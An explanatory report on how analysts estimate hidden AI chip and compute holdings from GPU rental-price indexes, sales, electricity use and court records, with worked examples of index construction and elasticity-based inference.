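# Estimating undisclosed AI chip and compute holdings from market prices and rental rates

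## What is a hidden compute holding, and what traces does it leave?

A hidden compute holding is a quantity of AI chips, or of the computing capacity they supply ("compute"), whose existence, owner or location is not public. The term covers lawfully bought chips that the owner has never mentioned as well as smuggled ones. No public register lists the world's AI chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many chips exist and who owns them, describes the available data as fragmented and incomplete. Analysts therefore look for traces of hidden holdings in chip prices and rental rates, manufacturers' shipments, buildings' electricity use, court filings and press reports.

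### Chips, servers and data centres

The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which processes large amounts of data simultaneously, while an ordinary processor handles a wider range of tasks (Singh, 2026, *Explained*). Nvidia sells the most GPUs, and Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own AI chips. AI chips are installed in servers, which are computers that combine several of them with memory, ordinary processors and network links. A typical server for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, holds eight. Nvidia's newer GB300 system fills a whole liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs and can need up to 142 kilowatts. A data centre houses the servers and supplies them with power, cooling and connections. It draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI.

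A company can use chips it doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of compute, but the cloud companies they rent from own virtually all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Those chips count as xAI's in ownership data but as Anthropic's in usage data. Chinese companies may also generally rent chips in data centres abroad, subject to end-use rules and sanctions screening, and ownership figures assign those chips to their foreign owners.

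### Four kinds of hidden holding

Smuggled chips are the best-known kind of hidden compute holding. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 1 October 2026, federal prosecutors arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer firm, and accused him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, prosecutors allege that the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore with papers that misstated their destination, but no court has yet tested the charges.

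Other chips are legal but not plugged in, and the press calls them "dark GPUs". Amazon's cloud division expected $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and another $3 billion every month after, according to internal emails from that month that Business Insider obtained and Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) summarises. Some racks went into intermediate warehouses because the data centres lacked the electricity to run them. At reported prices of about $3 million to $4 million per rack, $5 billion buys 1,250 to 1,670 racks, or 90,000 to 120,000 GPUs. Running them all could take up to about 240 megawatts, but they draw no power in a warehouse. Amazon defended staging finished hardware near its destination, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that the emails do not establish that all the racks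 are idle. TechRadar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also spoken of chips in inventory that he could not plug in.

A company can also operate its chips openly without disclosing how many it has. Google does not disclose its number of TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself. Amazon did not disclose its number of Trainium2 chips until February 2026, when it announced 1.4 million. A month earlier, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, based on satellite data, company statements and analysts' reports about Amazon's largest Trainium sites. The estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, even though the sites were enormous and Amazon was not trying to conceal them. Such comparisons are rare because owners seldom publish their own counts.

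The last kind, a secret state or corporate project, has no confirmed public example, and the literature treats it as a possibility. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that states expecting a global ban might stockpile compute beforehand, and that sensitive military sites could house it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as a hiding place. A company could also stockpile compute secretly by buying through a firm that nobody connects with it.

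These kinds overlap. A smuggled chip can sit unplugged in a warehouse or end up in a secret project, so adding separate estimates for each kind would count some chips twice.

### Measuring a holding

A bare count of chips says little, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion per second, and multiply by the number of chips:

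H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion per second)

For a mixed fleet, they add up the results. The fleet below is invented, but the conversion ratios are Epoch AI's. The power column is based on Epoch AI's figures for installed servers and excludes cooling.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2,000 | 0.315 | 630 | 1.9 |
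| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 14.5 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 4,000 | 2.53 | 10,120 | 8.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 20,000 | 0.656 | 13,120 | 17.4 |
| Total | 36,000 | | 33,870 | 42.2 |

The 4,000 GB200s supply slightly more compute than the 10,000 H100s and use less than 60% of the electricity. Converting a power reading into H100e therefore requires a guess about the mix of chips. H100e is also based on paper specifications, while real performance depends on memory, networking and software, so two fleets with equal H100e may differ a good deal in what they can do.

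Stock means the chips in existence on a given date, and flow means the chips sold over a period, usually a quarter. Nvidia's reported revenue is a flow. Its compute products brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. Analysts estimate the stock by adding up past flows and allowing for chips that have worn out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then, about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go live, and about 12 million if they take two. Ordinary installation delays alone could therefore account for 4 to 8 million H100e that had been sold but were not yet in use.

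A chip has both a purchase price and a rental rate, which is the price of using it, in dollars per GPU-hour. Prosecutors say Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers in one order. That is about $281,000 per server, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. One-year rentals of an H100 cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. At $2 an hour, a $35,000 chip has to be rented around the clock for two years to earn back its purchase price, before electricity and staff costs. Smuggled chips have a purchase price on the black market, but they have no rental rate if the buyer keeps them for private use.

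### What each trace can show

| Trace | Smuggled chips | Chips not plugged in | Unreported capacity | Secret project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Resale prices respond to supply | Idle chips add nothing to rental supply | Visible only if the owner rents it out | Its purchases look like any other demand |
| Sales and shipments | First buyer, seldom the last | Sold, but running or idle unknown | Often, through suppliers' revenue | Only purchases on the open market |
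| Electricity | Large sites, legal or not | Nothing | Large sites | Large sites, unless concealed |
| Legal and press records | The main source | Leaks and executives' remarks | Company filings | Whistleblowers and spies |

Prices are the easiest trace to collect but the hardest to attribute to a particular holder. Rental rates rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI attributes the rise mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already known to be large buyers of compute. Rates are more useful when a company's spending is known. Anthropic was spending an estimated $3.58 billion a year on cloud compute by the end of 2024. Dividing that by an assumed $1.95 per H100e-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. For OpenAI, Epoch AI could compare this method with a conversion from the electrical capacity that OpenAI had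 disclosed. The two estimates were close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million H100e, but further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

Sales records cover nearly every chip when it is first sold, but many chips are hard to trace after that. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to the immediate customer, often a server assembler, and there may be a middleman between that customer and the eventual user. *The Closing Window* warns that once smugglers have the chips, there may be no formal records for investigators to follow. Investigators could also track the many other specialised components that data centres need, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using the documents of the firms that supply them.

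Electricity use is a better trace of large sites than of small ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper adds that a state might supply that much power from a hidden generator, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Satellite images are also better at revealing large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that the images reliably reveal facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, mainly by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

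Unlike the other traces, legal and press records provide names and routes, but only after someone is caught or talks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses such cases, with an allowance for those that never become public, to estimate how much compute was smuggled to China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Traces are stronger evidence in combination, but they still leave important questions open. US prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder who has pleaded not guilty, diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that, on paper, about $2.5 billion worth went to OBON, a company in Bangkok. Officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre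 space the servers would need. Nvidia replies that a start-up's growth plan is not a red flag. The officials have a point, since Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. But Amazon also had billions of dollars' worth of chips in warehouses that August without the power to run them. Sales and electricity data together can show that chips are not running where the paperwork puts them, but finding out whether they are in storage or in China requires a physical inspection.

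### Who wants the estimates

Forecasters of AI progress want to know the total stock of compute and its trend, because compute is a main input to building and running AI systems. Rough estimates are enough for them, because when the stock triples every year, an error of a factor of 1.8 amounts to about six months' growth.

Export-control officials particularly need to know how much compute China has, because the answer bears directly on whether the controls work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways, by counting every chip China could have obtained and by working out how much compute its AI models require. In Epoch AI's range of estimates for the end of 2025, smuggled chips made up most of China's AI compute at the high end and were a secondary source at the low end.

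International agreements have the strictest detection requirements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which nobody may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility, or about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. Satellites can't reliably detect sites smaller than about 600 times that limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape notice if a state tried to hide them. The draft treaty therefore relies on mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, inspections and whistleblowers as well as remote detection.

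Investors worry about chips that earn nothing. Chipmakers may not know how much data-centre capacity is being built and how much is idle, according to a Wall Street Journal column excerpted in The Week's *Data centers*. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI build-out, estimated in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry might be in storage or without power, a figure Infobae repeats. For comparison, Nvidia's total compute revenue from February 2022 to October 2025 was about $264 billion. Sales have continued since then, so the estimate is not impossible, but supporting it would take far more evidence than one company's emails.

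## What do published GPU rental prices measure?

Published GPU rental prices mostly measure what it costs to rent a few chips at short notice from a specialised cloud company. Most AI compute is sold or rented on other terms, or never reaches the market. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked the public to help it understand how this market works. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives its preliminary view that private deals between two parties account for most of the market's value, and that the parties tend not to disclose them.

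Two kinds of company rent out AI chips on a large scale. Hyperscalers are general-purpose cloud giants such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while neoclouds such as Lambda and Nebius specialise in GPUs and have usually charged less. Both offer spot, on-demand and contract rentals. Spot customers pay a fluctuating rate and can lose the chips when someone else wants them, on-demand customers pay an hourly list price, and contract customers commit to a fixed term, often a year or more. The same H100 therefore has several rental rates at once, and anyone building a price index has to choose one or mix them.

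### How an index is built

Index builders work from advertised rates, survey answers or completed deals. Advertised rates are the easiest to collect because software can read them from providers' systems every hour, but there may have been no rentals at those rates. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that advertised rates often change only after contract prices have moved. Surveys and brokers' quotes cover private deals but depend on what participants choose to report. Completed deals are the best evidence of what someone paid, but the data come only from venues that share their records.

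CF Benchmarks, a British company that publishes reference prices, has written out a complete set of rules. They are still a draft, but they show how much happens between the raw quotes and the published number. The CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) takes on-demand list prices for a single H100 from 15 providers, leaves out hyperscalers, and produces a new value every hour as follows:

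1. Convert every quote to dollars per GPU-hour. Remove duplicates, unverified marketplace machines and quotes more than 24 hours old.
2. Average each provider's quotes, and drop any provider whose average has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted value.
3. Take the median of the remaining averages, and drop any provider more than 60% away from it.
4. Give every remaining quote equal weight, but cap each provider at 25% of the total. Share the excess among the other providers in proportion to their number of quotes.
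5. Publish the weighted mean. If fewer than five providers remain, republish the previous value.

The invented example below applies these rules to six providers. Provider A is a marketplace with many cheap listings.

| Provider | Quotes | Average quote | Weight before cap | Weight after cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | $2.00 | 60% | 25% |
| B | 3 | $2.40 | 15% | 28% |
| C | 2 | $2.80 | 10% | 19% |
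| D | 2 | $3.00 | 10% | 19% |
| E | 1 | $3.50 | 5% | 9% |
| F | 1 | $6.00 | Dropped | Dropped |

The median of the six averages is $2.90. F is more than 60% above that, so the index excludes it. The index comes to $2.59, or $2.32 without the cap. B's share ends up above 25% because the draft applies the cap only once. The same quotes therefore give $2.32, $2.59 or $2.90, depending on whether the index builder counts every listing, caps each provider's share or takes the median provider.

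The filters that protect an index from errors and manipulation can also hide a real increase in supply for a while. Suppose A has a large batch of previously unadvertised chips to rent out and cuts its price by 45% within the hour. Step 2 drops A, which leaves only four providers, and the index stays at $2.59. A series of smaller cuts would pass the filter, but the cap would still limit A's influence however many chips it offered.

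Index builders can handle differences in contract length by including only one term. CF Benchmarks accepts only on-demand quotes, and Pulse, another on-demand index, leaves out the discounts that some neoclouds offer for committed use or for renting several GPUs at once. SemiAnalysis instead tracks each term separately, from on-demand up to five years.

### Silicon Data, Ornn and SemiAnalysis

Three firms produce the best-known H100 indexes. Silicon Data launched its daily index in May 2025. According to Silicon Data (2025), the index draws on 3.5 million price points from a range of rental platforms and adjusts for differences in H100 configurations. The version that financial traders intend to use covers only on-demand rentals from neoclouds.

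Ornn's index uses only completed transactions, according to FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts*. Ornn also records utilisation, the share of chips in use. Friedman's *Three GPU Markets, Three Volatility Regimes* compares Ornn's utilisation data with daily spot prices for three types of chip.

SemiAnalysis tracks the contract market by surveying more than 100 buyers, sellers and neoclouds every month about the price of one-year H100 rentals. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks the results against transaction data and deals it helps to arrange. The prices are based on the customer paying 25% in advance, so they are not quite comparable with pay-as-you-go rates.

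| | Silicon Data | Ornn | SemiAnalysis one-year index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Prices from rental platforms | Completed transactions | Survey, checked against deals |
| Term | On-demand | Spot | One year, 25% paid in advance |
| Frequency | Daily | Daily | Monthly |
| Firm's other stake in the market | Backed by DRW, a trading firm | Runs a compute exchange | Helps to arrange rentals |

All three firms have a commercial stake in the market they measure. DRW plans to trade futures based on Silicon Data's index, and theCUBE says Ornn matches compute buyers with sellers and also sells data. These interests don't prove that the numbers are wrong, and firms close to the market see deals that outsiders do not. But an analyst who bases a claim about undisclosed chips on one index should check that index against another whose owner has different interests.

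### Why the figures disagree

In mid-October 2026, a measure of advertised H100 rental rates was 29% higher than a measure of completed rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals, which it does not name, stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October. Advertised on-demand rates for the week had a provisional median of $3.53.

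The difference between asking and paid prices is only part of the explanation. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, while the advertised sample had 36 listings from 34 providers, so a small cloud with a high list price counted about as much as a large one. One figure also covers a single afternoon and the other most of a week. Silicon Data's on-demand index was close to the lower figure that month, at $2.77, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times column. That suggests the choice and weighting of providers matter a good deal. But because EconoTimes does not name its transaction index, the two lower figures may not be independent.

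The transaction index had risen 4.6% in the previous 30 days. The gap between the two measures was about six times as large as that rise, so an analyst who switched measures partway through a chart would show a large price change that never happened.

Different series can also disagree about the trend. SemiAnalysis publishes a second H100 series, an hourly composite that mixes advertised prices from many venues with its contract surveys. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains that hyperscalers get more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. The same page gives these prices for the H100:

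| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell 1%. The composite did not reflect one of the sharpest shortages the market has had, probably because of the weight it gives to hyperscalers. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's chief executive says that neoclouds' on-demand rates had risen 15–20% since January, while hyperscalers' H100 rates had started higher and stayed fairly stable.

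The "sold out" entries matter as much as the prices. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so a shortage first shows up as fewer available chips. The price can stay flat whether the market is calm or has nothing left to rent. SemiAnalysis therefore considers utilisation a better day-to-day indicator of demand for on-demand rentals than price.

Mixing price series can also exaggerate a fall. According to Al Bayan, the H100's hourly rate jumped to $8 in early 2024 and dropped below $2 in late 2025, a decline of more than 75%. Over about the same period, SemiAnalysis' composite roughly halved, and the midpoint of its range for one-year contracts fell by about 40%. The $8 figure is far above any one-year price of the time, while a rate below $2 in late 2025 fits a one-year contract better than an on-demand rental, so part of the reported decline may come from comparing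 two products.

Including other chips widens the range further. The investor Tunguz found that Ornn's price for the B200, the newer Nvidia chip, more than doubled in six weeks in the spring of 2026, from $2.31 to $4.95. SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 in its composite for April and reported customers competing to pay $14 for B200 spot capacity at Amazon. The $14 rate is seven times the bottom of the one-year H100 range for March. If a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, as the similar GB200 does, the gap shrinks to a little under threefold, and the remainder comes from differences in rental term and provider.

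Price spreads are so wide that even insiders can describe the market differently. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a reference guide to Silicon Data's indexes, quotes the firm's head of research, who wrote in June 2026 that the firm saw no "dramatic swings" in rental prices. Ornn's B200 price had doubled two months earlier. Both descriptions may be accurate for what each firm tracks.

### How much of the world's compute do these markets price?

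Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI compute that rents at a public price. The CFTC asked about this share in its request for comment. It also cited the economist Federico Bandi's estimate that the services of all AI compute installed at the end of 2025 are worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

That range is consistent with the chip counts. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by then. If they all ran continuously, Bandi's lower figure would equal about $2.45 per H100e-hour, close to what neoclouds charge. The upper figure would require a price of more than $7 per H100e-hour.

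Several large blocks of this compute never appear in a rental index. Google runs much of its own work on its TPUs, and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent mostly through private deals. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into short-term rentals of under three months, mid-term contracts, and long-term deals of four or five years, in which labs reserve whole clusters of 50 megawatts or more. A 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In early 2026, by contrast, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none left.

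The neocloud short-term rental market is probably a few percent of the world's AI compute, and any one index covers only part of it. Suppose customers rent half of the world's AI compute, a fifth of the rented compute is on short terms, and neoclouds supply half of that. The neocloud short-term market would then be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5% of the total. These shares are assumptions, and the second is probably too high, since SemiAnalysis describes short-term rentals as in many cases leftover capacity. Even so, 5% of 20 million H100e is 1 million H100e, well below the 1.6 to 1.7 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. One-year contracts add more, but the public knows about them only through surveys.

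A small market can still set a useful price. Benchmark American crude oil is a small fraction of world production, as Al Bayan notes, yet buyers elsewhere price their oil against it. The public and private markets for compute are similarly linked. When the large labs run short of compute, they also rent on shorter terms, and when they renew their old H100 contracts, those chips don't return to the market. SemiAnalysis calls the one-year segment the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market because it picks up this overflow demand. Some customers also sublet part of their clusters, which adds private capacity back to the public supply.

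The links are looser than in oil, though, because barrels of a given grade are nearly interchangeable, while rented GPUs differ in location, network and level of service. Traders who tried to create a market in internet bandwidth in 1999 struggled to agree on a standard unit, and the attempt collapsed along with its main backer, Enron. A few large sellers can also influence compute prices. The CFTC worries that a provider could move an index by changing its posted rate, by steering capacity away from a venue that the index covers, or by declining to trade while the index is sampling prices. Andrawes Bahou, the head of the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that on-demand markets have so little trading that their prices would be cheap to move, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). So a dip in one index may reflect a decision by a single company that has no hidden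 chips.

### What forward prices add

A forward price is a price traders agree today for compute they will use later. It separates price changes traders expected from those they did not. Suppose that in January the forward price for June is $2.50, and that in June the actual rate is $2.20. The January price already reflected every new data centre traders knew about, so the 12% shortfall must come from something else, such as weak demand, faster installation, or supply nobody had counted. Traders may also have paid a premium in January to avoid risk, so some of the shortfall might have been expected.

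Compute suits this use better than oil in one respect. Traders can store oil and sell it later, which ties today's price to next year's, but they can't store an unused GPU-hour. A forward price for compute in 2027 therefore mainly reflects expected supply and demand that year, much as with electricity.

Prices for contracts of different lengths imply a rough forward curve. If a one-year rental costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year rental costs $2.30, then, ignoring interest, the second year costs 2 × $2.30 − $2.40, or $2.20 an hour. Customers who sign the longer contract either expect rates to fall or have at least negotiated a price that assumes a fall. In April 2026 Silicon Data launched a forward curve, which SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the first standardised view of what GPU capacity will cost in future.

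Kalshi, a prediction market, followed in July with curves for Nvidia rentals. Contracts on a prediction market typically pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when the H100 rate is above $2.50 in December, a price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60% chance that it will be. Contracts at different thresholds together give a distribution of possible prices, which is more informative than a single forecast if enough people trade the contracts.

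The futures meant to bring in larger traders have not started trading. CME Group (2026), which runs several of the main US derivatives exchanges, announced them with Silicon Data in May and later set the launch for 5 October. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes one contract for the H100 and one for the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and traders could buy contracts for any month up to three years ahead. At $2.77 an hour, an H100 contract would be worth about $2,020. The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data's neocloud indexes, with no delivery of compute.

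On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). On 4 November CME agreed to a further 60 days, on condition that no rival exchange could list similar contracts in the meantime, so trading can't start before early 2027. Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained about the long review in August because Kalshi was offering a similar product. Intercontinental Exchange, another large exchange operator, plans futures on Ornn's transaction index.

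If both sets of futures start trading, the difference between their prices could be useful, because one would follow Silicon Data's on-demand prices and the other Ornn's completed deals. But futures have the same limits as the index they settle against, so a contract on neocloud on-demand rates would still provide little direct information about the long-term private deals through which the largest users get their compute.

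### Which series suits which inference

The best price series for converting a company's known spending into a number of chips is a contract rate for a term close to the one the company signed. At October's advertised median of $3.53, $1 billion a year pays for about 32,300 H100s running constantly. At the transaction price of $2.74, it pays for 41,700, and at $2.40, the middle of SemiAnalysis' one-year range for April, it pays for 47,600. A company that spends that much almost certainly has a contract, so using advertised rates would underestimate its fleet.

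Detecting a sudden release of hidden chips onto the rental market requires daily neocloud transaction data, preferably alongside utilisation data. A seller who needs to rent out chips quickly would probably use a marketplace or offer a discount, and neither would change a hyperscaler's list price. Raw quotes are better than a finished index for this purpose because the index's filters and caps may remove the listings that would show the release.

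A hidden buyer is more likely to show up in the one-year contract series, where demand from large users spills over, and in reports of providers with nothing left to rent. But the monthly survey is slow, and the buyer's effect looks like an ordinary increase in demand. SemiAnalysis' composite would be a poor choice because it barely moved during the shortage of early 2026. SemiAnalysis also tracks prices for the four- and five-year deals in which labs reserve whole clusters, but it sells that data to institutional subscribers, and its free index covers only one-year H100 contracts.

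## Can a hidden quantity be worked out from a price?

An analyst can convert a change in rental rates into a number of hidden chips, but the result depends on how strongly customers and owners respond to price, and on how fast demand and known supply are growing. Nobody knows these quantities well for AI compute. Under different plausible assumptions, a 20% rise in rental rates could mean that someone has withdrawn a third of the market's chips, that there are no hidden chips, or that hidden chips have entered the market.

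### Which way do hidden chips move rental rates?

A hidden holding can raise rental rates, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on what would have happened without it. The table below assumes that chipmakers are selling everything they can produce, so every hidden chip is one that another buyer did not get.

| What happens to the chips | What would have happened otherwise | Effect on rental rates |
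|---|---|---|
| Their owner stockpiles them | A cloud company would have rented them out | Rise |
| Smugglers sell them to a Chinese cloud company, which rents them out | A cloud company elsewhere would have rented them out | Fall in China, rise elsewhere |
| A company uses them privately | The company would have rented the same number | None |
| A secret project uses them | The project would not have existed | Rise |

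Private use can leave rental rates unchanged because the market loses both a chip and a customer for it. Often the two losses only partly cancel out. Suppose a company secretly buys 100,000 H100s and would otherwise have rented 80,000. The market loses 100,000 chips of supply and 80,000 of demand, so rates change as if only 20,000 chips had disappeared. Smuggling may have a similarly weak effect on rates outside China. Chinese companies may generally rent chips abroad, so some users of smuggled chips would otherwise have rented from foreign data centres.

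Rental rates also reflect only the net effect of all hidden holdings. If stockpiling removes 5% of a market's supply and smuggled chips add 5%, rates don't move.

Private owners can respond to the rental market too. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an analysis of how to power American data centres, treats the H100's rental rate of $2.40 an hour as the minimum value of an hour of private use. An owner who got less from a chip could rent it out instead. This link between private fleets and public prices is weaker for hidden fleets. Advertising chips for rent risks revealing them, so their owner may keep them off the market even when rates are high.

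### From a price change to a quantity

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers reduce the quantity they rent when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which owners increase the quantity they offer. Both are positive numbers here. Demand growth means how much more customers would rent if the price had stayed the same, and supply growth is the equivalent for known chips. If someone then withdraws a share of capacity, two things happen:

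change in quantity demanded = demand growth − demand elasticity × change in log price

change in quantity supplied = supply growth − share withdrawn + supply elasticity × change in log price

The price settles where the two changes are equal. Setting them equal and solving for the price gives:

change in log price = (share withdrawn + demand growth − supply growth) ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

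An analyst looking for hidden chips needs the same equation the other way round:

share withdrawn = (demand elasticity + supply elasticity) × change in log price + supply growth − demand growth

Logarithms make the equation additive, and small log changes are close to percentage changes. A 20% rise in price is a log change of 0.182. If demand and known supply haven't changed and the elasticities add up to 0.5, the share withdrawn is 0.5 × 0.182, or about 9%. If the elasticities add up to 2, it is about 36%. The formula is an approximation that overstates large withdrawals, and an exact calculation with constant elasticities gives 31% in the second case. With either method, the estimate varies by a factor of more than three depending on the elasticities, even without uncertainty about growth.

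*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cloud computing: 1.2 for Amazon's early public cloud in 2013, between 0.63 and 0.94 on average in a more recent study, and about 0.5 in another. None of these studies measured demand for AI chips. Elasticity also differs across the computing market. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya) found that demand was extremely inelastic for buying and renting servers but modestly elastic for the public cloud.

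Supply elasticity depends on the time available and on how many chips are idle. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) estimates that a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, and *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud* (Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues, 2017) treats data-centre supply as fixed in the short run. Owners can still respond within days by listing idle machines or subletting part of a cluster. Supply elasticity is therefore close to zero when nearly all chips are in use and can be large when many are idle.

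Agricultural economists have used the same formula in reverse, to estimate an unknown price from a known quantity. In *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012) studied the American requirement to turn maize into fuel, which diverted about 5% of the calories in the world's four main staple crops. They estimated a supply elasticity of 0.11 and a demand elasticity of 0.05. Dividing 5% by the sum of the two, 0.16, gives a price rise of about 31%. Across several versions of their model, the estimated rise ranged from 29% to 39%. They could be this precise because they knew the size of the diversion and had almost 50 years of data on harvests and prices.

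Berry and colleagues also point out that uncertainty about elasticities skews a price forecast upwards. Suppose someone withdraws 10% of capacity, and the elasticities are equally likely to add up to 0.5 or 2. The log price rises by 0.20 or 0.05, which averages 0.125. Using the average sum of 1.25 instead gives 0.08. So an analyst who uses average elasticities will underestimate the average effect of a hidden stockpile on prices. Estimating a quantity from a price doesn't have this skew, because it involves multiplying the price change by the elasticities, but the range of possible answers is just as wide.

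### What uncertain growth does to the answer

The example so far assumes that demand and known supply stay the same, which is never true of AI compute. The next table shows the share withdrawn that the formula gives for a 20% price rise under different growth rates in demand and known supply. A negative share means hidden chips have been added to the market.

| Sum of elasticities | Demand grew 10 points less than supply | Equal growth | Demand grew 10 points more | Demand grew 20 points more |
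|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 9% | −1% | −11% |
| 1 | 28% | 18% | 8% | −2% |
| 2 | 46% | 36% | 26% | 16% |

An analyst who thinks the elasticities add up to 1, and that demand outgrew supply by between 0 and 20 points, can't tell whether 18% of the market has vanished or a small amount has been secretly added. Errors of this size are easy to make. Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 implies average growth of 32% a quarter, or 27 points on the log scale. Demand growth is even harder to estimate, because nobody observes how much customers would have rented at last quarter's price.

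Known supply is also uncertain, because sold chips take time to start running. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, a quarter of the expected supply would be missing if installation took six months instead of three. An analyst who didn't know about the longer delays would count the missing supply as withdrawn, even though its owners were waiting for buildings or electricity.

### Why past prices don't reveal the elasticities

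Estimating the elasticities from records of past prices and quantities can go wrong, for a reason Working (1927) explained in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* A demand curve gives the quantity customers would buy at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity sellers would offer. The records contain only the point where the two curves crossed on each date. If only supply shifts, the points trace out the demand curve, and if only demand shifts, they trace out the supply curve. When both shift, a line through the points may match neither. Working argued that the line more closely resembles the curve that has shifted less.

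Between the end of 2024 and October 2025, for example, the middle of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year H100 contracts fell from $2.00 to $1.70 an hour. If the amount of compute rented grew in line with the world's stock, it rose to about 2.5 times as much. Treating those two points as a demand curve gives an elasticity of about 6, several times any estimate for cloud computing. Over the next five months the stock kept growing but the price rose by 38%, so the same method would imply that customers rent more when prices go up. Demand was growing in both periods, and the method misattributes that growth to the change in price.

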